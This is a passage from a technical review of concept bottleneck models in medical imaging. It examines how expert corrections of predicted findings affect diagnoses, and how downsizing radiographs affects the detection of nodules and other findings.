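The true labels may also have leaked information about the grade. Readers recorded bone spurs and hardened bone only for people who had reached at least grade 2 on the original 0-to-4 scale in either knee at some visit. The dataset that Koh and colleagues used set these findings to zero for everyone else. If someone with a low grade had a faint spur, an oracle correction would therefore mark the spur as absent, which is wrong about the knee but a good clue to the grade. A radiologist looking at the same film would report the spur, so the model would not get that clue.

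### Why true findings can raise the error

In one of the knee models, true findings slightly increased the error. The reason lies in how Koh and colleagues trained it. They compared three methods:

- **Independent:** f learns to predict the grade from the true findings, and g separately learns to predict the findings from the image.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the findings that g predicts, including its mistakes.
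- **Joint:** g and f learn together, and training minimises (error in the grade) + λ × (error in the findings).

In joint training, λ sets how much weight the findings get. The main joint model for knees used λ = 1 and improved when its findings were corrected. The model that got worse used λ = 0.01, so training penalized it little for inaccurate findings as long as the grade was right.

A network trained in this way can use the value labelled "bone spur" to hold its own code for the finding instead of the true grade. Suppose it outputs 1 when the spur is grade 2, and f has learned to double that number, so the prediction is correctly 2. If a radiologist corrects the 1 to 2, f doubles it to 4, which isn't on the scale. The radiologist's correction was accurate, but f had never learned to use the true grade.

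A milder form of this mismatch affects the other methods. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others because f had learned from true findings but received predicted ones. It did best when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten findings. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a model that performs better without corrections and one that makes better use of them.

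How much corrections help also depends on the design of f. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network they had used for f with a weighted sum, corrections helped less, even though the models had been about equally accurate before any correction. They couldn't explain why. A model's accuracy, for the diagnosis or for the findings, is thus not enough to predict whether corrections will work, so researchers have to test the effect of corrections directly.

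### Chest X-ray models that ignore corrections

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, carried out such a test on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They call a model's capacity to benefit from corrections its intervenability:

intervenability = average of (error before the correction − error after it).

Researchers wanted to know whether an expert could also correct an ordinary network, which has no list of findings to edit. Their method has three steps.

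1. Train a small extra model, called a probe, to read the findings from the network's internal activity.
2. When an expert supplies the correct findings, change the internal activity as little as possible while bringing the probe's reading close to them.
3. Let the rest of the network compute the diagnosis from the changed activity.

The researchers also tuned some networks to respond to corrections. They supplied the true values for a random half of the findings and adjusted the last part of each network until it gave better answers after these corrections.

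| Model | AUC on MIMIC-CXR without corrections | Effect of oracle corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.789 | None |
| Ordinary network with a list of findings added after training | 0.801 | Slight benefit, none, or harm |
| Concept bottleneck model trained from the start | 0.765 | Less benefit than in the tuned network |
| Ordinary network tuned to respond to corrections | 0.808 | Clear benefit |

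The results on CheXpert were similar. Tuning made the network responsive without making it less accurate when nobody corrected it.

The failures are striking because the task was easy for anyone who knew the true findings. The models used 13 labels, such as edema and fracture, to predict whether the film showed any finding at all. Yet the ordinary network's answers got no better when it received the correct labels. It had learned to answer from other features of the image, and changing its activity to fit the findings left those features largely in place.

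For the same reason, the tuned network's success is less impressive than it looks. It shows that a network can learn to respond to corrections, but a radiologist who has already checked the findings doesn't need help deciding whether any are present. A harder test would require a diagnosis that the findings suggest but don't establish. The labels also came from written reports rather than the films, so a "correction" in this experiment could contradict what the film shows.

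Corrections may sometimes have done harm because findings were missing from the models' lists. Laguna and colleagues created artificial data in which the answer depended on 120 facts, of which the models' lists included only 30. Corrections then worsened the predictions of the model whose list had been added after training. The researchers suspect leakage, in which a predicted finding carries information about the answer beyond the finding itself. For example, a value of 0.7 for "opacity" might partly reflect an enlarged heart that isn't on the list. A radiologist who changes the 0.7 to 1 corrects the opacity but removes the information about the heart.

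### How much perfect corrections are worth

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (August 2026), Ma and Gilhuijs measured the benefit of oracle corrections for three kinds of suspicious lesion. They replaced every wrong finding in the test cases with the true one and left the step that derives the diagnosis from the findings unchanged. Only 10% of the patients used in training had labels for individual findings, because radiologists' time is expensive. To make up for the missing labels, the researchers used figures for how common each finding is in benign and malignant lesions.

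| Lesion | AUC with predicted findings | AUC with corrected findings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses on mammograms | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications on mammograms | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

For breast masses, the diagnosis would hardly improve even if an expert corrected every wrong finding, so checking the shape and edge of each mass would take a radiologist's time for little benefit. Most of the remaining errors must come from how the model derives the diagnosis from the findings, or from signs of cancer that aren't among the findings it uses.

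The gain for lung nodules is much larger, but the model was predicting radiologists' opinions rather than biopsy results. A nodule counted as malignant if the radiologists' median score for suspicion was above the middle of the scale, and Ma and Gilhuijs left out nodules with a score exactly in the middle. The findings treated as correct, such as a spiky or blurred edge, also came mostly from radiologists' scores. Radiologists who see spikes on a nodule tend to consider it suspicious, so giving the model their findings helps it predict their opinion. This does not show whether the findings would also help it predict cancer. The model was also fairly poor at recognising the nodule findings, with an average AUC of 0.64, which left more to correct.

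Ma and Gilhuijs point out that their simulated expert knows which findings are wrong. A real radiologist would have to check the correct findings too, and might make some of them wrong.

An average gain can also hide how many patients a correction harms. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore count the two effects separately, much as one can count right and wrong overrides:

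error after corrections = error before + harm − useful gain.

Harm is the total increase in error among cases that corrections make worse, and useful gain is the total decrease among cases that they improve, both divided by the number of all cases. Developers can train a model to keep harm low, but this can also reduce the gain, since a model that ignored every correction would do no harm. In an invented example, a model starts with an error of 0.50, and corrections bring harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.15, so the error falls to 0.40. A second model, trained to keep harm low, is safer to correct but benefits less. It starts from the same error, and corrections bring harm of only 0.01 but a gain of only 0.06, so the error falls to 0.45.

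Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound, where the findings describe features of a lump such as its edge and orientation. They compared models trained to do well on average across possible corrections with models trained to do well under the worst correction. They tested seven combinations of training data on three collections of images. In all 21 comparisons, from the same starting predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the useful gain by more. A hospital choosing the model with the least harm would have picked the less helpful one on all three collections.

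### Altered findings as training material

Corrections could also improve a model permanently, so that radiologists don't have to keep fixing the same kind of error. In October 2026, Thapa, Quest and colleagues tried something close to this in *Beyond Explanation*. They added a list of ten findings to an existing chest X-ray network and tested it on CheXpert 5×200, a set of 1,000 films divided equally among five conditions.

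An algorithm looked for cases the model got wrong. In each, it identified the findings with the most influence on the right answer and tried setting them to 0 or 1 until the model's answer became correct. The researchers then retrained f on these altered lists of findings, paired with the right answers, and left the image network unchanged.

Accuracy rose from 57% to 59%, and the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.84. The AUC rose by 0.06 for both consolidation and atelectasis but fell by 0.03 for edema. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 190 films, 38 for each condition, in which case the model classified four more films correctly than before. Even if those were the only four answers that changed, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

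The team also ran tests on ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic. Accuracy stayed at 85.0% on one test set and rose from 74.0% to 75.3% on a harder one.

These results do not show a benefit of expert correction. Experts at the Mayo Clinic helped choose the ultrasound findings and assess the results, but an algorithm altered the findings used for retraining. It made whatever changes produced the right diagnosis, even to findings that were already correct. For example, if the model had correctly reported an opacity but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, the algorithm could delete the opacity. Testing expert correction would require retraining one copy of the model on findings corrected by radiologists and another on findings altered by the algorithm, then comparing the two on new patients.

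### Twelve dermatology experts

All of the corrections so far were simulated. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people make them. They recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in skin disease, and showed each of them the same ten photographs of either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model listed 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified the growth as malignant or harmless. It was right on seven of the ten.

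Each finding had a slider, and the model's diagnosis updated as soon as an expert moved one. Half the experts also saw a saliency map, a kind of heatmap. The experts then gave their own diagnosis.

Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders. They made 93 changes on what works out to 32 of the 120 readings. Furby and colleagues classified 48 of the changes as attempts to correct an error, because the expert had moved the slider once, to one end or close to it. The other 45 were smaller or repeated adjustments, often made to see how the model's output would change. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

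| | Experts who changed findings | Experts who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 7 | 5 |
| Right diagnoses | 55 of 70 (78.6%) | 39 of 50 (78.0%) |

Chance would easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.46). But with so few experts, the study could have missed a large effect. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from about 11 percentage points worse to about 12 points better. The experts also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how much they trusted the model.

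The experts were good at correcting the findings, a skill that the oracle studies assume. The model had been right about 91% of findings in earlier tests, so the experts had to be more than ten times as likely to change a wrong finding as a right one to avoid making the list less accurate. They seem to have managed this, because the findings generally became more accurate or stayed as accurate as before.

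The changes did not improve the model's diagnoses, which agreed with the expert's final diagnosis in 21 of the 32 readings both before the changes and after all of them had been made. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the findings differently than a dermatologist would. An expert might correct a feature she considers decisive without changing the model's diagnosis.

Experts accepted the model's diagnosis in 82% of readings when they left the sliders alone and in 66% (before any changes) when they used them. Since the model was right on 70% of the photographs, Furby and colleagues suggest that working with the findings helped experts trust it the right amount. It is at least as plausible that experts used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

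Overall, the experts were right in 78.3% of readings, compared with 70% for the model alone. The study had no group that worked without the model, so the experts might have done just as well by themselves. Experts who saw saliency maps were right more often than those who didn't (81.7% against 75.0%), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

In a second experiment, 104 people who were not professional players played blackjack with advice from a similar model, whose "findings" were facts about the cards. Some had an accurate model and others a less accurate one. Among players who could edit the findings but had no saliency map, those who edited the less accurate model's findings chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who left them alone. With the accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. The overall benefit of editing was not statistically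 significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if corrections help mainly when there are many errors to correct.

### When the expert is unsure of a finding

Radiologists often can't be sure whether a finding is present. In Duggan and colleagues' study, individual radiologists barely agreed with each other on lung nodules, so correcting a model may only replace its guess with a radiologist's.

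In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Barker and colleagues propose letting experts enter a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the radiologist thinks patient A is 50% likely to have an enlarged heart. If she has to answer yes or no, the probability of heart failure rises to 77% with a yes or falls to 31% with a no. If she can enter 0.5, it comes to 55%, close to the 54% average of those two results.

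A simple weighted sum handles the value 0.5 sensibly, but a network that has learned only from definite findings may not. Collins and colleagues tested this on CheXpert films, where the task was again to tell whether there was any finding at all. They simulated experts with varying degrees of uncertainty and gave the simulated answers to models trained on definite labels. Even a little uncertainty made the corrections noticeably less useful, and more uncertainty reduced their usefulness further.

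Some of that loss is unavoidable, since "maybe" contains less information than "yes". But part of it came from training, because models that had also learned from uncertain labels made better use of uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels helped even when their uncertainty didn't match the expert's. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, probably because the labels then contained little information about the findings.

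The simulation spread uncertainty evenly over all findings. Real radiologists are sure about some and unsure about others, and are likely to be unsure about the same faint shadows that the model misreads. They may also express their doubts in words. Collins and colleagues studied bird photographs whose annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and found that their results depended on the number they assigned to each word. CheXpert also has an "uncertain" label, but it can mean either that the radiologist was unsure or that the software couldn't interpret the report.

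Overwriting the model's value also discards the model's evidence, which may be better than the radiologist's. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about an opacity might change the model's probability from 0.9 to 0.5. A formula could instead weight the two judgements of each finding, as one did for the 227 chest-film radiologists, so that the radiologist's answer adjusts the model's value without replacing it.

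### Choosing which findings to check

Checking a dozen findings on every film could take longer than making the diagnosis, so a useful system would direct the radiologist to the few that could change it. For patient A, raising the values for opacity and pleural disease to 1 would leave the probability of heart failure below 50%, and lowering them would reduce it further. Only correcting the heart finding can change the diagnosis, so a radiologist with time for one check should check the heart.

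Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate this choice. They approximate f with a few short decision trees that show which combinations of findings most influence a particular case, and ask a person to check those first. On bird photographs, this identified more useful corrections than random choice or a weighted-sum ranking. For news articles and restaurant reviews, the trees again needed the fewest corrections to fix a wrong answer, while the weighted-sum ranking did worse than random choice.

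Shen and colleagues didn't test on medical images, and their simulated person always knew the right answer. For chest films, a ranking of which findings to ask about would also need to account for how reliably radiologists recognise each one. A possible nodule might influence the diagnosis more than any other finding, but asking about it helps only if the radiologist can judge it better than the model.

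## What a model loses when a radiograph is shrunk

A radiologist may judge a possible nodule better than a model simply because the radiologist sees it in more detail. Digital chest films are usually 2,000 to 3,000 pixels across, but software often shrinks them to 224 to 512 pixels a side before a model analyzes them. No later step can recover the lost detail, and this loss also affects how useful an expert's corrections seem.

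### Why models get small images

The number 224 comes from research on everyday photographs. Many image networks learned from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of them, at 224 by 224 pixels. That is enough to tell a car from a dog, as *MetaChest* points out, but the shadows that distinguish one chest disease from another are often very faint. Researchers usually start from a network that has already learned from ImageNet and keep its input size, though they can use a larger one. *Enhancing Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification Using an Improved Ranking Loss* describes one team that added two layers in front of such a network so that it could take films of 1,024 pixels, and another whose 768-pixel model reached the top five in a chest X-ray competition.

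The other reasons are memory and time. During training, a graphics card has to hold the intermediate results of every layer for each image it is working on, and the memory this takes grows with the number of pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 21 times as many pixels as one of 224 by 224. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used a card with 48 gigabytes of memory to process 128 films at a time at 224 pixels, but only 16 at 1,024. Training at the larger size took a median of 21 times as long, ranging from about 5 to 94 times depending on the network and the films.

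Even modest projects face long training times at higher resolutions. In *Deep Learning Classification of Chest X-Ray Images* (Majdi, Salman and colleagues, 2020), training a network to recognise enlarged hearts at 320 pixels took 19 hours. If training time rises in proportion to the number of pixels, the same job at 1,024 would take about eight days. *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*, a paper on tuberculosis, argues that researchers should choose an image size to suit the data, not their available hardware.

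### A 5 mm nodule in pixels

The width of a finding in pixels is

(width of the finding / width of the film) × number of pixels across the film.

For a nodule 5 mm wide on a film 43 cm wide, this gives:

| Pixels across the film | Width of one pixel | Pixels across the nodule | Pixels in the whole nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,056 | 0.14 mm | 36 | about 990 |
| 1,024 | 0.42 mm | 12 | about 110 |
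| 512 | 0.84 mm | 6 | about 28 |
| 320 | 1.34 mm | 3.7 | about 11 |
| 224 | 1.92 mm | 2.6 | about 5 |

When the radiograph is shrunk to 224 pixels, the nodule's outline is lost, so a smooth edge looks the same as a spiky one. The nodule appears as five slightly pale pixels, which could just as well be a blood vessel seen end-on.

A pneumothorax often appears as a fine white line at the edge of the lung, and shrinking the image can make that line fainter. If the software averages neighbouring pixels, a line narrower than one new pixel blends with the darker area beside it. The fraction of contrast it keeps is roughly the line's width divided by the pixel's width. A line 0.5 mm thick would keep about 60% of its contrast at 512 pixels and 26% at 224.

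Shrinking a radiograph removes almost none of the information needed to identify an enlarged heart. A heart 16 cm wide still spans 83 pixels on the smallest image. Doctors usually call a heart enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest, and an error of one pixel hardly changes that proportion.

Majdi and colleagues shrank films to 320 by 320 pixels, from sizes such as 2,828 by 2,320, and expected their network to miss nodules smaller than 10 by 10 pixels on the original. That limit looks optimistic, because on a film 43 cm wide, ten of the original pixels span about 1.5 mm and shrink to about one pixel. The network's AUC was 0.73 for nodules and 0.92 for enlarged hearts. Image size may explain some of the gap, but the researchers also blame the small number of films with nodules and the difficulty of seeing nodules near bone.

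### Experiments from 2020 to 2025

Sabottke and Spieler published an early test in *The Effect of Image Resolution on Deep Learning in Radiography* (2020). They tried image sizes from 32 to 600 pixels and got the highest AUCs between 256 and 448. Larger images, up to 600 pixels, seemed to waste computing power.

Jang, Seo and Kim (2020) came to a different answer for a narrower task, locating nodules and masses on chest films. They trained two networks on 1,736 films and tested them on 352 films with a nodule or mass and 352 normal ones. According to the European Society of Radiology's *Optimal matrix size of chest radiographs for computer-aided detection on lung nodule*, a size of 896 pixels worked best for abnormalities of various sizes.

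In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) tested resolutions up to 1,024 pixels on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays that its publishers had already shrunk to that size. The table shows the AUC for eight of the collection's 14 labels.

| | 256 pixels | 512 pixels | 1,024 pixels | Change from 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
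| Nodule | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.803 | +0.042 |
| Pleural thickening | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.796 | +0.039 |
| Emphysema (damaged air sacs) | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.937 | +0.037 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.850 | +0.034 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.877 | +0.019 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.879 | +0.002 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.908 | +0.002 |
| Mass | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.829 | −0.001 |
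| Average of all 14 | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.842 | +0.015 |

Emphysema and fibrosis can affect much of the lung, yet their scores rose almost as much as the score for nodules. The gain seems to depend on how fine the telling detail is, not on how large the diseased area is. The table also helps explain Sabottke and Spieler's result. Between 256 and 512 pixels, the average score didn't improve, and the scores for half of the conditions fell slightly. Anyone who had stopped at 512 would have concluded that 256 was enough. But Wollek and colleagues gave no margins of error, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

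They also checked whether the networks' heatmaps pointed to the right place. At 256 pixels, the highlighted area matched the location of none of the 18 nodules, compared with 11 at 1,024 pixels. They suspect that a network that cannot resolve a nodule learns to rely on misleading clues elsewhere in the image. This is plausible because an AUC of 0.761 is far above chance, so the network must be getting information from somewhere.

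The researchers acknowledge, though, that the zero is partly due to the heatmap's large cells. At 256 pixels, this type of network produces a heatmap of only 8 by 8 cells, each more than 5 cm wide on the patient. A highlighted block of four cells covers about 12 times the area of the average nodule's box, which is too much to count as a match even if the nodule lies inside it. For enlarged hearts, the heatmap did better on the smaller images. It matched 27 of 28 hearts at 256 pixels but 15 of 28 at 1,024, where it tended to highlight only parts of the heart. The AUC was the same at both sizes. A radiologist who uses heatmaps to check a model would therefore see quite different ones depending on the image size.

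Ul Haque, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of image resolution on automated classification of chest X-rays*, trained two kinds of network on MIMIC-CXR at four sizes, up to 2,048 pixels. Some findings were easier to recognise on large images, but many others on small ones. In the team's first results, from 2021, the AUC for pneumothorax rose at every step, from 0.856 at 256 pixels to 0.887 at 2,048, while the AUC for an enlarged heart fell from 0.816 to 0.799. Combining networks trained at different sizes worked better than any one of them. The team took this as a sign that each size brings out different information, although averaging several networks often helps even when they all use the same size.

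*Sharpness Matters* (Kulkarni and Yi, 2025), which looked only at pneumothorax, reports the largest effect. Kulkarni and Yi trained networks at six image sizes on a set of 10,675 films, then tested them on held-out films from the same set and on 726 films from elsewhere. On the held-out films, the AUC was 0.90 at 224 pixels and 0.97 at 1,024. On the outside films, it was 0.68 and 0.84. Anyone who tested the 224-pixel network only on the held-out films would have thought it performed respectably. The paper also says that the AUC at the largest sizes fell by less than 0.08 on the outside films, which doesn't fit its own figures of 0.97 and 0.84, but the advantage of larger images is clear either way.

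Shrinking a mammogram also obscures small findings more than large ones. *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification* tested eight image sizes, from 256 by 128 to 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Masses are visible on quite small images, while scattered calcifications need larger ones. The researchers saw no sign that images larger than 2,048 by 1,024 would help.

A radiograph can lose shades of grey as well as pixels. *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis*, a study of a lung disease caused by dust, compared JPEG files with DICOM, the format hospitals use, which can store many more shades. With JPEG, accuracy was 0.87 at 256 pixels and 0.89 at 512. With DICOM, it was 0.90 and 0.95. The validation set had 495 patients, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the 0.95 is at least five points above the other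 results. Most public collections of chest films have already been converted to 256 shades, and an experiment that varies only the number of pixels can't measure the effect of that conversion.

### What larger and newer networks gain

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, first released in October 2025 and revised in April 2026. They used 816,183 films from seven collections, six of adults and one of children. They focused on DINOv3, a family of networks that Meta trained on web images without labels, partly at high resolution. They trained these networks, the earlier DINOv2, and networks already trained on ImageNet further on chest films, and compared the results.

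Increasing the image size from 224 to 512 pixels raised the AUC by a median of about 0.01 in adults. The next table groups the findings by type and gives the best AUC at each size, averaged over the collections.

| Type of finding | 224 pixels | 512 pixels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small focal lesions, such as nodules | 0.786 | 0.821 | 0.035 |
| Findings that depend on a boundary, such as pneumothorax | 0.872 | 0.896 | 0.023 |
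| Diffuse findings, such as pneumonia | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.009 |
| Large structures, such as an enlarged heart | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.002 |

This is the order expected from the geometry. The gain also held in other hospitals, where networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did better at 512 pixels on two outside collections, by 0.008 to 0.015. The seven labels tested did not include nodules, the group with the most to gain.

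Increasing the resolution further, to 1,024 pixels, seldom helped. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made 15 comparisons across three collections and found only two statistically significant gains in AUC, of 0.010 and 0.007, both on MIMIC-CXR. AUC fell in several other comparisons, once by 0.079. The researchers recommend 512 pixels for adult chest films because training at 1,024 typically took almost five times as long.

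In children, even raising the resolution to 512 pixels made no clear difference. The test set had only 1,397 films, too few to detect a gain of 0.01, and none of the labels (pneumonia, inflammation of the airways and "no finding") depends on seeing a small spot.

### Why the experiments disagree

The network's design explains part of the disagreement. A network like the ones Ul Haque and colleagues used builds its answer from local areas of the image. On a larger image, each area covers less of the patient's chest. The edge of a collapsed lung still fits inside one, but a whole heart may not.

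Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested two designs. One, ConvNeXt, works from local areas of the image. The other, a vision transformer, cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and relates every square to every other. At 224 pixels, each square covers about 3 cm of the patient, and a 5 mm nodule fills 2% of it. At 1,024 pixels, the nodule fills more than 40% of a square, which should make it much easier to detect. But the network then has to relate 4,096 squares instead of 196, far more than in its initial training.

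How well a model copes with larger images depends on its pretraining. The two largest drops at 1,024 pixels, 0.079 and 0.066, were in transformers that started from ImageNet or DINOv2. The transformer that started from DINOv3, which Meta had prepared for larger images, never changed by more than 0.004. On a Vietnamese collection, going from 224 to 512 pixels lowered the AUC of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet from 0.883 to 0.864, but raised that of a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet from 0.880 to 0.897. Even with the same films and labels, a study's conclusion about whether larger images help could therefore depend on which model it tested.

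Tuning also affects the results. Kulkarni and Yi searched for the best training settings separately at each image size, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used one learning rate throughout to keep the comparison even. A setting that suits 512 pixels may work poorly at 1,024. This could partly explain why Kulkarni and Yi saw a large benefit at 1,024 pixels and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues saw almost none, though Kulkarni and Yi also studied a single condition in which fine detail is important.

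Wrong labels can matter much more than image size. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues deliberately flipped 10% of the training labels in the Vietnamese collection, the AUC of the DINOv3 transformer fell from 0.903 to 0.847, a drop more than five times the typical gain from going to 512 pixels. This much noise is severe when findings are rare. If 5% of patients have a finding and 10% of all labels are flipped at random, only about a third of the resulting positive labels are correct.

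Errors in the test labels shrink the measured benefit even if the model itself is unaffected. Let a be the share of films labelled positive that really show the finding, and b the share of films labelled negative that do. If the errors are unrelated to the model's scores, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If a is 70% and b is 5%, a true gain of 0.05 shows up as 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.033. The measured gain may be even smaller for nodules, because many public labels come from written reports, and a model that finds a faint nodule the report left out is marked wrong.

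### Nodules inside an average

Most of these experiments report one main result, the average AUC over all labels. Wollek and colleagues average over fourteen labels, so the gain of 0.042 for nodules raises their average by only 0.003, about as much as random variation between two training runs might.

The average also depends on which labels a collection has. For ConvNeXt with DINOv3, going from 224 to 512 pixels raised the average by 0.019 on ChestX-ray14, whose labels include nodules, masses and pneumothorax. The gain was 0.003 on films from intensive care units in Aachen, whose six labels include an enlarged heart and pleural effusion but no small lesions. The two collections differ in other ways, but the labels alone would lead one to expect a larger gain on ChestX-ray14.

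Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues judged 1,024 pixels only by averages, which weakens the case against that size because an average can hide a gain for one type of finding. They broke down their results by finding only for the step from 224 to 512 pixels. MIMIC-CXR had ten labels in their study, one of them "lung lesion". If 1,024 pixels had raised the AUC for lung lesions by 0.05 and left the other nine unchanged, the average would have risen by 0.005. For a program meant to find early lung cancer, the gain on lesions could be well worth the extra training time.

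A separate figure for nodules still combines large ones with small ones. The 18 nodules that Wollek and colleagues checked had boxes with an average area of 5,527 pixels on the 1,024-pixel film. A square of that area would be 74 pixels wide, or about 3 cm on a film 43 cm wide. Boxes tend to be a little larger than the nodules inside them, but these nodules were clearly several times wider than 5 mm, and most would still have spanned a dozen or so pixels after the image was shrunk to 224. The loss for the smallest nodules is probably greater than the loss measured in any of these experiments.

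## How small images and small computing budgets can hide or erase the benefit

Shrinking a radiograph can erase a nodule, and a radiologist who has to work from the small copy can't point out what it no longer shows, so her corrections look less useful than they are. If only the model uses the small copy, her corrections look more useful than they are, because she is fixing extra mistakes that the shrinking caused. Shrinking can also waste corrections used for retraining, because a network can't learn to find a nodule that is no longer in the image. A team with little money or computing power may also test so few films, or train so few models, that it misses a real gain.

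### One radiologist, 2 nodules or 20

In an invented example, 100 films each show one nodule. A model finds 50 of the nodules on shrunken films and 80 on the originals. A radiologist then checks the films where the model found nothing. She spots 40% of the missed nodules if she has the original films, but only 10% if she has the shrunken copies.

| | Radiologist sees shrunken films | Radiologist sees originals |
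|---|---|---|
| Model reads shrunken films and finds 50 | She adds 5, total 55 | She adds 20, total 70 |
| Model reads originals and finds 80 | She adds 2, total 82 | She adds 8, total 88 |

The same radiologist recovers between 2 and 20 nodules. An experiment that gave her the original films and gave the model shrunken copies would correctly show that her corrections raised sensitivity by 20 percentage points. But a hospital that gave the model larger images would find 80 nodules without any correction, ten more than the small-image model finds with correction.

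An expert who corrects a good model's readings on a poor display could make them worse. Suppose the model marks 80 real nodules, and she deletes one in twenty because she can't see them on her copy. If she adds 2 that the model missed, she has still removed 4, so the corrected reading has 2 fewer real nodules than the model's.

Most networks would probably gain less from bigger images than the jump from 50 to 80. If the small-image model found 70 nodules, she would add 12, compared with 8 for the better model. The example also assumes that she catches the same share of either model's misses. Nodules that a good model misses may lie behind a rib or the heart, where she would struggle too, so 8 may be too high. The 5 may also be too high, because she and the model miss many of the same nodules when both work from shrunken films.

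### How much detail radiologists need

Radiologists may need less detail than one would expect. In *Spatial resolution and chest nodule detection* (Toomey, McEntee and colleagues, 2010), 12 radiologists read 30 chest films, half of which contained one simulated nodule. They read the films at 1,500 by 1,500 pixels and again at 300 by 300, with software enlarging the smaller version to fill the same space. They rated their confidence that a nodule was present from 1 to 6, and their performance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

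A 300-pixel film has one twenty-fifth as many pixels as a 1,500-pixel one and is about the size that many networks take in. If radiologists can find a nodule at that size, low resolution doesn't explain why a network misses it. But the set contained only 15 nodules, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists also weren't allowed to enlarge the films or adjust the contrast, as they would at work, which may have reduced the advantage of the sharper version. The result applies only to nodules like the simulated ones, and smaller or fainter nodules could disappear at 300 pixels.

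At high resolutions, extra pixels seem to make little difference. In *Digital storage phosphor chest radiography* (2001), readers had similar AUCs on "2K" and "4K" films, which are roughly 2,000 and 4,000 pixels across. For subtle changes in the lung's supporting tissue, the AUC was 0.73 on 2K films and 0.72 on 4K films. A 2,000-pixel display therefore seems good enough for most purposes, but it shows far more detail than a network gets from an image 224 pixels across.

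CT gives a clearer example of radiologists missing nodules because of lost detail. A thick CT slice blends a small nodule with the lung above and below it, just as shrinking a film blends it with the lung on either side. In *Spatial resolution enhancement using deep learning improves chest disease diagnosis*, four radiologists looked for 132 solid nodules. Each found 21% to 26% of them on slices 5 mm thick and 44% to 46% on slices 1 mm thick. When software estimated thin slices from the thick ones, they found 37% to 39%. Much of the information must therefore have been present in the thick slices, or in what the software had learned from other scans, but in a form that was hard for people to use.

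If radiologists lost about half their ability to spot missed nodules on shrunken films, as they did on thick CT slices, the radiologist in the invented example would add 10 nodules to the weaker model and 4 to the better one on full-size films, compared with 5 and 2 on shrunken ones. If the result of Toomey and colleagues held for all nodules, she would add just as many on shrunken films as on full-size ones. The effect depends on how small and faint the nodules are, so one experiment isn't enough to determine it for all chest films.

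### Who saw which image

In the experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues showed high-resolution films that participants could enlarge and adjust for brightness and contrast. Poor displays therefore can't explain why the model's predictions didn't improve results on average.

The model worked from smaller images, since the published CheXpert network takes films of 320 by 320 pixels. It might have given better advice with more detail. But it was already more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the specialist panel, so its advice was worth using. The main analysis also covered opacities and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, many of which are large enough to stay visible in a smaller image.

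More recently, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest films. Two systems received no image, and the other six received the films at 224 by 224 pixels. Radiologists saw the same films at 512 by 512, about five times as many pixels. On a balanced set of 200 questions, two radiologists answered 86% and 82% correctly, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

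A radiologist who overrode these systems would probably improve on them considerably. The sharper image might explain some of that gap, but probably little of it. Lotfinia and colleagues list the difference in image size as a limitation, but the films with disease showed eight kinds of finding, none of them nodules, and they left out any whose marked area was smaller than 50 by 50 pixels on the 224-pixel film. On a film 43 cm wide, 50 pixels cover almost 10 cm. The fine line of a pneumothorax could still fade, but an enlarged heart or a large effusion would not.

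The researchers also repeated part of their work on 100 films at 512 pixels. They used a black rectangle to cover the area a radiologist had marked, then counted how many of each system's correct answers changed. At the larger image size, the share of correct answers that changed went from 34% to 28% in one system, from 15% to 17% in another, and from 37% to 31% in a third. The sharper films did not make the systems rely more on the marked area. The test did not measure accuracy or the effect of correction.

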